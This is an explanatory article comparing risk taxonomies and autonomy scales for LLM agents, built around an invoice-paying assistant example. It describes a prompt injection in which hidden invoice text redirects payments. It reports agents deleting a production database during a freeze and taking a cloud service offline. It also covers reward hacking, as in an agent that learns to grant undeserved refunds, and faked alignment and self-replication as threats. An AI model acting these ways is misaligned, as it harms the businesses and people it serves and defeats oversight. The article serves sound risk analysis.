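# Risk taxonomies for LLM-based autonomous agents: levels of autonomy and the move from information harm to physical harm

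## LLM agents, kinds of harm and what a risk taxonomy is for

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it only produces text. An LLM agent is software that connects such a model to tools, so that the model can choose and carry out actions over several steps towards a goal. Agents write and run code, deal with customers' requests and operate websites. Researchers, governments and companies have drawn up many risk taxonomies, which are schemes for classifying what can go wrong when agents act. The need for these taxonomies has grown as agents have become more widely used. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025, and their autonomy, the degree to which they act without a person, also rose.

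No single definition of an agent is generally accepted. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, which stresses that the system completes tasks independently for the user, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. This matters when counting risks because "agent" can mean a program that looks up one web page or one that works unattended for a day. There is some common ground. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as having some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps, in pursuit of a user-defined goal.

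### How an agent works

Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, describe an agent's operation as a loop. Consider an agent that summarises the invoices suppliers email to a company. The software that runs the agent gives the model a clerk's request and a list of tools. The model writes a plan (open the mailbox, find the invoices, note the sums and due dates) and then a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The software runs the call and adds the result, such as the text of an email, to the model's next input. The model uses that result to choose its next step. The cycle repeats until the summary is finished or until a person or a preset limit stops it.

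The model can act on the mailbox, or on anything else, only through the software around it, and the company can set limits in that software. IMDA's list of an agent's parts starts with the model and the instructions that set its role. Memory carries information from one step or session to the next. The ability to plan comes mostly from the model's training. Tools are functions that the model can call to read or change something outside itself, and permissions determine what the agent may see, use or alter with them. For example, an assistant might have a tool for the accounts database but permission only to read it. Faults can start in any of these parts. A plan may contradict the user's request, or the agent may call the right tool with the wrong input. Su and colleagues add that memory can preserve an early error, which the agent later retrieves and treats as fact.

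Suppose the company now extends its assistant in two steps. It starts as a summariser, which reads invoices and writes about them. It then becomes a payer, which can also send money and update suppliers' records in the accounts database. Finally, it becomes a door controller as well, raising the warehouse door when a truck arrives with goods on an open invoice and lowering it when the delivery is complete. The model and the rate at which it misreads things can stay the same throughout.

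### One mistake, three kinds of harm

Suppose two suppliers have nearly the same name, and the model mistakes one's invoice for the other's. The summariser then puts a false statement in its summary. If the clerk forwards that summary to the wrong supplier, the supplier also learns what the company pays a competitor. The false statement and the disclosure are both information harm, which is harm caused by content or data, whether through false or dangerous text or the exposure of something private.

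The payer makes the same mistake and overwrites the wrong supplier's record, and the next payment run fails because the records no longer agree. This is infrastructure harm, meaning the loss, corruption or interruption of computer systems and the services that depend on them. The door controller also makes the same mistake, treats the wrong delivery as complete and lowers the door on a driver who is still unloading. If no sensor stops the door, the result is physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to material objects.

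This three-way division is coarse. The payer also sent money to the wrong company, and that financial loss fits none of the three kinds. *AgentDoG* (2026), a taxonomy and monitoring system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, lists ten categories of real-world harm, including separate ones for financial, psychological and reputational harm. The three kinds also overlap. *SafeAgent* (2025) counts poor medical decisions among the risks to physical health, alongside mistakes in autonomous driving, and even a chatbot with no tools can tell a patient the wrong dose. That case begins as information harm and ends as physical harm. It differs from the warehouse door case because a patient or nurse has a chance to doubt the text before it leads to injury.

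Agents often remove that person. In Su and colleagues' example, a model hallucinates a file path, meaning that it confidently invents one that does not exist as described. A chatbot would give the user a wrong answer, but an agent may go on to run a deletion command on that path. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, traces the same change in concerns about language models, which have historically centred on harmful or inaccurate content. An agent with only reasoning tools can still, at worst, deceive its user, but tools that change things outside the agent make other kinds of harm possible.

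Such cases have already happened. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Replit coding agent deleted a business's live production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. In the same year, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The business's founder learned of the deletion only afterwards, and the people who lost the cloud service had never interacted with the agent.

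### Cause, kind and severity

The supplier mix-up was an error, but other causes can produce the same harms. A clerk might misuse the payer by telling it to pay a company that the clerk secretly owns. An outsider might trick it. The payer might also pursue a goal that its developer never intended. For example, if training rewarded it for clearing invoices quickly, it might learn to approve doubtful ones without checking them.

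In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) divide causes in a similar way. In misuse, the user instructs the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. A mistake is harm that the system did not foresee, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They add structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations and AI systems and could not have been prevented by changing only one of them. An outsider's attack has no obvious place in this scheme, since they define misuse as something the user does, but they state that their areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

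Outsiders usually attack an agent by prompt injection. They hide instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a fraudster could add a line of white text on a white background to an invoice, stating that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The clerk handling the invoice would not see the line, but the model receives the clerk's request and the invoice text as parts of one input and cannot reliably distinguish the clerk's instructions from those in the invoice. AgentDoG calls this form indirect because the instruction comes from a web page, document or screenshot that the agent observes. In the direct form, the instruction is in the user's own prompt, for instance in a passage that the user has copied from elsewhere.

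The effects of prompt injection depend on the agent's tools. It gives the summariser a false summary to pass on, costs the payer's owner money and could open the warehouse at night. Prompt injection is therefore a cause, and a list that puts it beside "data leak" or "unauthorised access" mixes causes with results. *AgentDoG* criticises earlier taxonomies for this and proposes three separate questions: where the risk came from, how the agent failed, and what harm followed. Its 32 labels cover 8 sources, 14 ways of failing and 10 kinds of harm, and can describe 1,120 combinations, though many will never occur. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) keeps the three questions and applies them only to behaviour that the monitor has already classified as unsafe.

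The questions are harder to keep separate than they seem. AgentDoG classes unauthorised access as a harm in its introduction and as a way of failing in the next section. IMDA's list of negative outcomes has a similar problem, with "unauthorised actions" listed alongside "data breaches" although one event can easily be both.

The kind of harm does not determine its severity. Physical harm can be minor, as when a closing warehouse door scuffs a pallet. *How are AI agents used?* mentions mistakes by agents that exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, an information harm on a scale that few warehouse accidents could match. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates severity on four criteria: how far the harm spreads, whether anyone can reverse it, how autonomous the agent was when it failed, and whether anyone could have detected the failure in time. The ratings are the authors' illustrative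 judgements and are not based on measurements.

### Risk as likelihood and severity

Risk combines how probable a harm is with how bad it is if it happens. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply:

expected harm = likelihood × severity

To take invented figures, suppose the assistant confuses two suppliers once in 1,000 invoices. If the result is a false summary, correcting it takes £5 worth of the clerk's time, so the expected harm is half a penny per invoice. If the result is a wrong payment that costs £2,000, the expected harm is £2 per invoice, four hundred times as much at the same error rate. Having a person approve each payment and catch nine mistakes in ten would lower the likelihood of a wrong payment, reducing the expected harm to 20 pence per invoice. A £200 cap on payments would instead lower the severity.

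An average like this is a poor guide to rare disasters, and there is no agreed way to weigh a leaked price list against a crushed hand. It often helps more to consider severity and likelihood separately, and IMDA sorts the features of an agent's use by which of the two they affect. Reversibility and the power to change data, not just read it, affect severity, while task complexity affects likelihood. Access to outside systems affects both, since an agent with such access can do damage there and can also pick up hidden instructions.

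The sources disagree about where autonomy belongs in a risk rating. IMDA places it under likelihood, on the grounds that an agent that plans its own work is less predictable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* makes it part of severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, says that people have more trouble intervening before a failure does harm when an agent acts on its own. This could support either placement, because a late intervention may fail to prevent the harm or may only limit it. Both placements seem defensible, but the difference matters when comparing ratings from the two schemes.

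### What makes a taxonomy useful

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, write that organisations use a risk taxonomy when testers attack an agent before launch to find its weaknesses, when a company assesses an agent's likely impact, and when auditors review risks and incidents. In each case, people need shared names for incidents that have happened and those that could happen.

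Researchers who study classification have listed criteria for a good taxonomy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites one list, under which a taxonomy should be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) gives another, which adds that each object should have only one place within a dimension and that different people should agree on that place. For agent risks, most of these criteria mean that a taxonomy should cover the cases, sort them consistently and help someone decide what to do.

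To be consistent, a taxonomy must first define what it classifies. Wang and colleagues, who built theirs from 695 reported incidents, point out that errors, harms and risks are different units and are not interchangeable. To check coverage, they reviewed 280 incidents that their search had left out, found 23 that belonged in the collection, and were able to place all 23 in their existing categories.

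However, a taxonomy can cover nearly every risk and still distinguish poorly between them, as an experiment by La Malfa and colleagues shows. They asked 26 workers to classify five agent risks each, using three different taxonomies. All three offered a fitting category in at least 96% of cases. But 52% of the classifications made with the AI Risk Repository's domain taxonomy fell into a single category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which is so broad that a manager learns very little from it. The workers found La Malfa and colleagues' own 15-category taxonomy slightly easier to use than a rival for generative AI (5.75 against 5.46 on a seven-point scale), but the test somewhat favoured it. La Malfa and colleagues had built their taxonomy mainly from risk scenarios written by a language model, and the test drew partly on scenarios produced the same way.

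Shah and colleagues group causes of harm by which countermeasures would work, and accept some overlap between the groups. For example, restricting who can use a system can help against a malicious user but not against a misaligned model. For a company choosing safeguards, this grouping may be more useful than perfectly exclusive categories.

### Four ways of organising agent risks

Existing taxonomies differ most visibly in their main headings, and the four described here would each put the fraudster's invoice in a different category. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows the stages of a model's life from data preparation to use. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* groups failures by the desirable property they violate. *AI Agents Under Threat* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the agent's components as its headings, and Su and colleagues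 arrange risks by level of autonomy.

| Organised by | Typical headings | Example | Place of the fraudster's invoice | What it tends to obscure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of development | Data, training, deployment, use | Wang and colleagues (full-stack survey) | Deployment and use | Differences among the many things that go wrong after release |
| Desired property | Safety, privacy, fairness, robustness | *Trustworthy Agentic AI* | Safety, robustness or both | Chains of events that violate several properties |
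| Component | Perception, reasoning, action, memory | Deng and colleagues | Perception, where the text enters | Faults that arise between components |
| Autonomy | Levels of independent action | Su and colleagues | The level at which the agent can pay unaided | Failures that occur at every level |

Much of the last column follows a comparison in *From Thinker to Society* by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who propose their own autonomy-based framework and judge the alternatives rather harshly. They fault component-based work for treating the parts of an agent as isolated, but Deng and colleagues devote half of their scheme to an agent's interactions with its environment, its memory and other agents. The full-stack survey, which Zhang and colleagues describe as focused on static models, has a part on agents and their tools. *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (2025), their example of organising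 by property, divides its subject into the internal and external components of an agent. In practice, most taxonomies use more than one organising principle.

The choice depends largely on who has to act. Stages are a natural guide for a developer, who can filter training data, while an engineer securing an existing agent will want to check its parts one by one. A compliance officer works from a list of properties the company has promised. The manager who bought the invoice assistant may have no say over its training or internal design, but can still decide whether it pays suppliers unattended or waits for the clerk.

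## What a level of autonomy measures

The manager needs a scale of autonomy to decide how far the invoice assistant may act alone. Most of the many existing scales have five or six levels, running from a person doing all the work to a system working without human involvement. Some measure what the user does, others what the model controls, and others how capable the system is, so an agent at level 1 on one scale may be at level 5 on another.

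### Scales for undersea robots and cars

Numbered levels go back to research on remote-controlled machines. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. A robot had to make some adjustments itself because there was no time to send the operator a picture and wait for a command. The operator could still make decisions that were less urgent. Sheridan and Verplank therefore applied their ten-level scale to one elementary decision at a time.

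Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, list the lowest levels. At level 1 the human does the whole task. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it also recommends one, and at level 4 it selects an action and the human decides whether to go ahead. At level 5 the computer also carries out the action, but only if the human consents. By level 10 the human has no role.

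In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage could have its own level. For example, a program might collect every invoice unaided but leave a clerk to choose whom to pay. Rating each stage separately is more exact than giving the whole task a single number, but it creates many combinations. If each stage has ten possible levels, a task has 10,000 possible profiles, and the operator has to know which one is in force.

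The car industry rates a whole driving system with a single number. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the six levels in J3016, the standard from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). At level 0, the driver does everything. At level 1, one automated function assists the driver. At level 2, the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4, the car needs no driver under specified conditions, and at level 5 it never needs one.

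One number is enough for driving because everyone knows what the task is. The task consists of steering, braking, watching the road and a fairly short list of other things, so an engineer can check whether the car does all of them. The conditions matter just as much, since levels 4 and 5 differ only in where and when the car can drive itself. A manufacturer can write those conditions down (certain roads, daylight, no snow) and test the car in them. Machines that do other tasks need different lists. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) treats a level of automation as a property of a given task, and points out that manufacturers have set levels to suit their own industries and that ships work in an unusual environment.

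An LLM agent asked to "sort out the invoices" comes with no such list of tasks or conditions. People also disagree about what autonomy means. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), definitions of autonomy in AI usually refer either to the absence of human oversight or to the ability to act in and adapt to a complex environment. A simple script that runs overnight is autonomous only in the first sense, and a strong coding agent whose user checks every line is autonomous only in the second. The paper therefore uses separate levels for supervision and capability. Most scales for LLM agents have only one set of levels, so their designers have had to decide what those levels measure.

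### The user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They regard autonomy as a design choice, and show this by describing how one agent, with the same model, tools and request, would work at each of five levels. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Each level is named after the user's role.

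At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent helps when asked, by suggesting search terms, summarising a report or completing a line of code. It may propose an action but carries it out only if the user agrees. The user also decides questions of preference, such as which sources to rely on.

At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work, with the agent reading reports while the user analyses the data. The user can change the agent's work directly or take it over at any time.

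At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent does most of the planning and work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which strand of the literature to examine more closely. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may no longer be able to take control.

At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan for information only and consults the user when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The user can also specify in advance which actions need approval. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks for confirmation. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise affect the work.

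As of June 2025, Feng and colleagues placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. Their examples of level 5 were Voyager, an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft*, and The AI Scientist, which automates research.

The user on this scale is whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. If an AI purchasing agent asks the invoice assistant to pay a supplier and then approves each step, the invoice assistant is working at a low level of autonomy, even though no person has seen the payment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels for rating the risk of companies' own agents, but describes them as autonomy in relation to a human user. This is narrower than the original, and probably safer for a company that wants the level to show whether a person is involved.

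The scale is also not entirely independent of capability. Feng and colleagues propose to find an agent's level by running it on test tasks without help, and then with increasing help from a user, until it reaches a set success rate. An agent that succeeds alone counts as level 5. But this test measures how much help the agent needs to do well, whereas the definition of a level is based on how much user involvement the developer designed in. If two agents were both built to run unattended, the worse one would get a lower level, even though no user takes part in the work of either.

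*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) makes a different objection, that Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a user-interface decision for particular tasks and leave out sustained self-directed behaviour. This seems a fair description, but focusing on the interface is hardly a defect for the manager with the invoice assistant, because that is the part the company can change.

### Control of the program

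*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its scale on the program instead of the user. Its five levels, adapted from earlier work, depend on how much of the program's flow the model determines: which steps run, in what order, with what inputs and for how long. The last column here shows what each level could mean for the invoice assistant.

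| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine | As an invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Everything | A script sends each email to the model and prints the summary |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | How each function works | The model labels an email "invoice" or "other", and the script files it |
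| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | What functions it carries out | The model calls the supplier look-up and fills in the name |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | The model searches, reads, compares and pays until it judges the job done |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing | The model writes its own program to reconcile the accounts and runs it |

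Mitchell and colleagues' description of the tool-call level doesn't quite match their sample code. In the description, people control which functions the program carries out, but the code lets the model choose the tool as well as the inputs.

A larger difficulty is that "people" can mean developers or users. In most rows it means developers, who wrote the functions long before anyone used the agent. Feng and colleagues are concerned with the user, who may or may not be present while the agent runs. Mitchell and colleagues say that rising levels mean both less input from the user and less code from the developers. The two often fall together, but a developer can let a model write any code and still require the user to approve every line before it runs. The five levels don't account for that approval.

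In the text of the paper, Mitchell and colleagues describe a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", and contrast it with semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. A coding agent that waits for approval is therefore semi-autonomous by this description, but fully autonomous by the wording of the levels. Since they argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, whether their argument covers such an agent depends on which wording a reader applies.

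### Driving levels without a road

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the SAE levels to agents in general. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They mention but do not adopt another sense, in which autonomy grows with the range of actions open to an agent. They grade an agent's effect on its surroundings on a separate scale of efficacy. They replace the driver with a "principal", which is usually one or more people but can be another AI system.

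At A.0 the agent acts only as the principal dictates. At A.1 it can do a single automated task, and everything else happens under the principal's direct oversight. At A.2 it can do a range of tasks, while the principal stays engaged and ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do all tasks in certain circumstances, and the principal provides oversight when those circumstances do not hold. At A.5 it does all tasks without oversight or control.

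Along this scale, the number of tasks rises from one to all, and the amount of supervision falls. In a car the two move together because the list of tasks is fixed. For the invoice assistant, the meaning of "all tasks" is unclear. If it means the jobs the company gave the assistant, even a very limited program can do them all. But an assistant measured against everything an accounts clerk does may never get past A.2, however little anyone supervises it.

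The "certain circumstances" of A.4 are equally hard to define. A carmaker can specify roads and weather, but the circumstances of an agent that reads email include whatever anyone chooses to send it, such as the fraudster's invoice with its hidden line of text. A developer could list the tasks and conditions for each agent, which would give the levels a definite meaning, but only for comparing agents with the same list.

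### The capability that makes a role workable

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) focuses mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least about as well as people. Morris and colleagues first grade systems by performance. In Lassiter and Bent's summary, an emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, a competent one matches at least the median skilled adult, an expert one reaches the 90th percentile, an exceptional one reaches the 99th, and a superhuman one outperforms everybody. Morris and colleagues apply these grades separately to narrow systems, which do a clearly limited task, and to general ones.

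The scale of autonomy describes the role the AI plays and estimates which grade of system is likely to make each role workable in practice.

| Level | Role of the AI | Division of work | Example | Likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Not applicable |
| 1 | Tool | The human controls the task and automates dull parts of it | Grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
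| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it | Summarising a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI |
| 3 | Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and the human guides it or does sub-tasks | Using AI for scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
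| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

A general system can take on a role at a lower grade than a narrow system can, because its abilities are uneven. An emerging AGI is mediocre on average but may already be competent or even expert at some tasks, and it can act as a consultant on those.

Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but does not require them. Morris and colleagues point out that even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, people may want a car with no automation for teaching a learner, holding a driving test, enjoying the drive or coping with weather that makes the sensors unreliable. Like Feng and colleagues, they treat the level as something people choose. But they also hold that capability sets an upper limit on the level, whereas Feng and colleagues stress that even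 a weak agent can run unattended on simple, well-defined tasks.

The top levels of the two scales differ more than their descriptions suggest. Morris and colleagues say that their idea of a level 5 agent implicitly includes acting as people intend without continuous oversight and knowing when to consult them, which makes level 5 something like a qualification. Feng and colleagues' level 5 describes a design that gives the user no way to take part, so the agent has nobody to consult. This difference explains how Morris and colleagues could describe autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked" while Feng and colleagues already had two examples of level 5, one of them playing *Minecraft*.

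### The same four cases on each scale

The differences are easiest to see when all four scales rate the same agents. The first agent, from Feng and colleagues, has only a calculator as a tool and processes large volumes of figures in the background without supervision. The second is a coding agent that writes and runs commands on a programmer's computer, with the programmer approving every command. The third is the same coding agent on auto-approve, a setting in which the software carries out commands without asking, although the programmer can still interrupt and redirect it. The fourth is a warehouse robot. A language model controls it through a fixed set of movements and asks a worker before each one.

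Feng and colleagues call the calculator agent highly autonomous. The other placements in the table come from applying each paper's definitions, and some are debatable.

| Case | Feng and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator agent, unsupervised all day | Level 5 | Tool call, or multi-step agent if the model decides when to stop | A.1 by number of tasks, A.5 by oversight | Level 1 |
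| Coding agent, programmer approves every command | Level 1 by approvals, 3 or 4 by planning | Fully autonomous agent | A.2 | Level 2, or 4 if the agent leads |
| Same coding agent on auto-approve | Level 4, or 5 if the programmer can only switch it off | Fully autonomous agent | A.4 | Level 4 |
| Robot that asks before each movement | Level 1 by approvals, 3 or 4 by planning | Multi-step agent | A.2 | Level 2, or 4 if the robot leads |

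The calculator agent can be placed at either end of an autonomy scale. Feng and colleagues' definitions put it at the top because no user takes part. Under Morris and colleagues' definitions it is a tool, since arithmetic is a routine part of somebody else's task and needs no advanced AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale allows both ratings. The agent does a single automated task, which is A.1, but it also does everything it has to do without oversight, which is A.5.

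Levels on Mitchell and colleagues' scale cannot be converted into levels on Feng and colleagues' scale, because an agent can move on either one without moving on the other. Turning on auto-approve moves the coding agent up Feng and colleagues' scale, since the programmer no longer takes part in each step. Its level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale stays the same, because its model and tools have not changed and the model was already writing and running new code. Conversely, if a developer lets a closely supervised agent write its own code instead of choosing from fixed functions, the agent rises to Mitchell and colleagues' top level but may stay at the same level on Feng and colleagues' scale.

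The coding agent with approvals is hard to place even on Feng and colleagues' scale. Its programmer approves every command, whereas the approver at level 4 is asked only about consequential actions. Feng and colleagues say that an agent has a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and approval before acting is one of the required controls at level 1. But level 1 also requires the user to do the planning, and here the agent plans. On this scale, planning and permission pass from user to agent together, but in coding tools the agent often does the planning while the programmer approves or rejects each step.

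None of the four ratings depends on how carefully the programmer approves the agent's actions. Feng and colleagues raise the problem of "rubber stamping", in which a bored user approves whatever appears. A programmer who does this has in effect switched on auto-approve, but the agent's level stays the same because its design hasn't changed.

The robot gets the same ratings as the approved coding agent on three scales. It ranks lower on Mitchell and colleagues' scale because it picks from fixed movements, while the coding agent writes new commands. Yet only the robot can break a worker's arm. Morris and colleagues' capability grades do not capture this difference either, because they concentrate on cognitive tasks. None of these levels measures the damage an agent could do, which depends on its tools, its permissions and the place where it works.

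### The same words for opposite roles

Labels can also cause mistakes, because two scales may use the same word for opposite roles. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, whom the agent asks for advice while leading the work, whereas on Morris and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the AI, which the person asks for help while leading. Anyone who reads "consultant level" in a product description without knowing the scale could get the relationship backwards.

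"Collaborator" means roughly the same thing on both scales, but it is level 2 for Feng and colleagues and level 3 for Morris and colleagues. The levels differ because Feng and colleagues label the user's role, which changes from collaborator to consultant as the AI takes over more of the work. Morris and colleagues label the AI's role, which changes from consultant to collaborator.

Other terms also vary in meaning. Morris and colleagues reserve "agent" for their highest level of autonomy, whereas Feng and colleagues call the system an agent at all five of theirs. Morris and colleagues also use "expert" for both a grade of performance and a level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's former product Operator at level 2, where the user is a collaborator, not an operator. Lassiter and Bent distinguish the three numbered scales by what each centres on: the agent's task performance for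 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, the agent's role for Morris and colleagues, and the user's role for Feng and colleagues.

Level numbers, like level names, can mean different things on different scales, and new scales keep appearing. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) has six levels for artificial teammates. At its level 3, an agent has full autonomy in some conditions and decides when to hand control back to a human. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also has six levels, which describe how much people intervene in research and, as the paper states, do not by themselves measure intelligence. At its level 3, a system selects and runs experiments on a question that someone else has set.

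Suppose the invoice company adopts a rule that agents at level 3 or below need no security review. On Morris and colleagues' scale, the rule exempts systems that act at most as a person's equal partner. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it also exempts agents that do most of the planning and work for a user who may be unable to take over. The company has to name the scale in the rule, and preferably repeat the definition of level 3.

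### One agent at several levels

Even on a single scale, one number can misdescribe an agent that has more freedom in some actions than in others, as most useful agents probably do. The payer might read email and pay invoices of up to £200 without asking, but wait for the clerk's approval on anything larger. This is level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because users at that level can set their own conditions for approval. But a payer that pays any sum and asks only when it meets a login screen could also be level 4.

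No simple way of combining the actions into one figure solves this. Suppose the payer takes 100 actions in a morning, reading 96 emails and making 4 payments. In one configuration, it reads emails without approval and the clerk approves the payments. In another, set up by mistake, the clerk has to approve each email before the payer reads it, but the payments go out without approval. The clerk approves 4% of actions in the first configuration and 96% in the second, so the second looks much better supervised, even though it can lose the company's money without anyone noticing.

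Rating the agent by its most autonomous action does not distinguish the two configurations, because each takes some action without asking. Averaging the levels is worse, because the levels are ranks and none of the papers shows that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

The alternative is to rate actions. Lassiter and Bent report four categories from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that suit this well, because each describes what happens between the system's proposal and the action. With human support, the system only makes recommendations. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person watching it intervenes. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without human involvement.

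The company could use all four for the payer. The payer might only recommend changes to a supplier's bank details, need approval for payments above £200, wait an hour before making smaller payments so the clerk can cancel them, and read email with nobody involved. The manager would learn far more from those four entries than from "level 4".

Setting a level of autonomy for each tool is close to what Sheridan and Verplank did in 1978, when they applied their levels to one decision at a time. It has the same drawback as the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. An agent with 50 tools needs 50 entries, or more if the level also depends on the amount of money or the recipient. Somebody has to write the entries and keep them up to date, and a clerk using the agent has to remember which payments it makes without asking.

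The entries can also change while the agent is running. In some F-16 fighter aircraft, the pilot flies until a computer detects an imminent collision with the ground. The computer warns the pilot and, if the pilot does not respond, levels the aircraft. Morris and colleagues likewise expect people to give one system different levels of autonomy in different circumstances. A programmer can change a coding agent's level by turning on auto-approve, so a record of the level at which the company first approved the agent may be out of date within hours.

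## Taxonomies that assign threats to autonomy levels

If each level of autonomy had its own threats, the manager could look up the invoice assistant's level to see what to guard against. The two fullest attempts at such a list are surveys. Su et al. (June 2025) describe five levels, from scripted chatbots to agents nobody has built. Zhang et al. (March 2026) use three levels and reserve the highest for groups of agents.

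The idea of assigning risks to autonomy levels predates both surveys. In 2023 Morris and colleagues gave example risks for each of their levels, such as loss of skill through over-reliance at level 1, targeted manipulation at level 2, mass job losses at level 4 and concentration of power at level 5. Most of these are effects on society and would not help an engineer decide what to block. Mitchell and colleagues sorted risks by how they change as autonomy rises. Some exist at every level because they come from the underlying model, some grow with autonomy, and some arrive together with benefits. The two surveys go further by tying particular attacks and failures to particular levels.

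### Five levels, from scripts to value-aligned agents

Su and colleagues adapt their levels from Morris and colleagues. They keep the names "tool", "consultant" and "collaborator" for levels 1 to 3, and add a "reflective" agent at level 4 and a "value-aligned" agent at level 5.

| Level | What the agent can do | Example | Threats added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, tool | Follows a script and keeps no memory | Chatbot that answers common questions | Few, because its behaviour is so limited |
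| 2, consultant | Keeps limited memory and plans for specific tasks | Alexa or Siri running a routine | Prompt injection, exploitation of ambiguous wording |
| 3, collaborator | Plans, acts through tools and adjusts the plan to the results | AutoGPT, BabyAGI | Tool misuse, memory poisoning, instability over long tasks |
| 4, reflective | Reviews its past behaviour, revises its strategy and works with other agents | Reflexion | Reward hacking, unstable values, errors that reinforce themselves |
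| 5, value-aligned | Pursues lasting goals in many fields, in line with human values | Samantha, the fictional assistant in the film *Her* | False appearance of alignment, hoarding of resources, self-replication, manipulation |

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile material in what an agent stores, so that the agent retrieves it later, perhaps during an unrelated task. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success while defeating its purpose. Su and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that reviews each conversation afterwards, learns that refunds end disputes quickly, and eventually offers refunds even to customers who should not get them. They connect reward hacking with level 4 because the fault comes from the agent's ability to change its own strategy, with no attacker involved.

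They also describe these capabilities mathematically, using a constrained Markov decision process. This is a standard model of an agent that seeks reward over many steps while keeping certain costs within a budget. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every cost i

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action, R is the reward, and Cᵢ is a cost with budget dᵢ. E is the expected value, and γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. For the payer, R might count the invoices it clears and C the money it sends to wrong accounts, with d set at £500.

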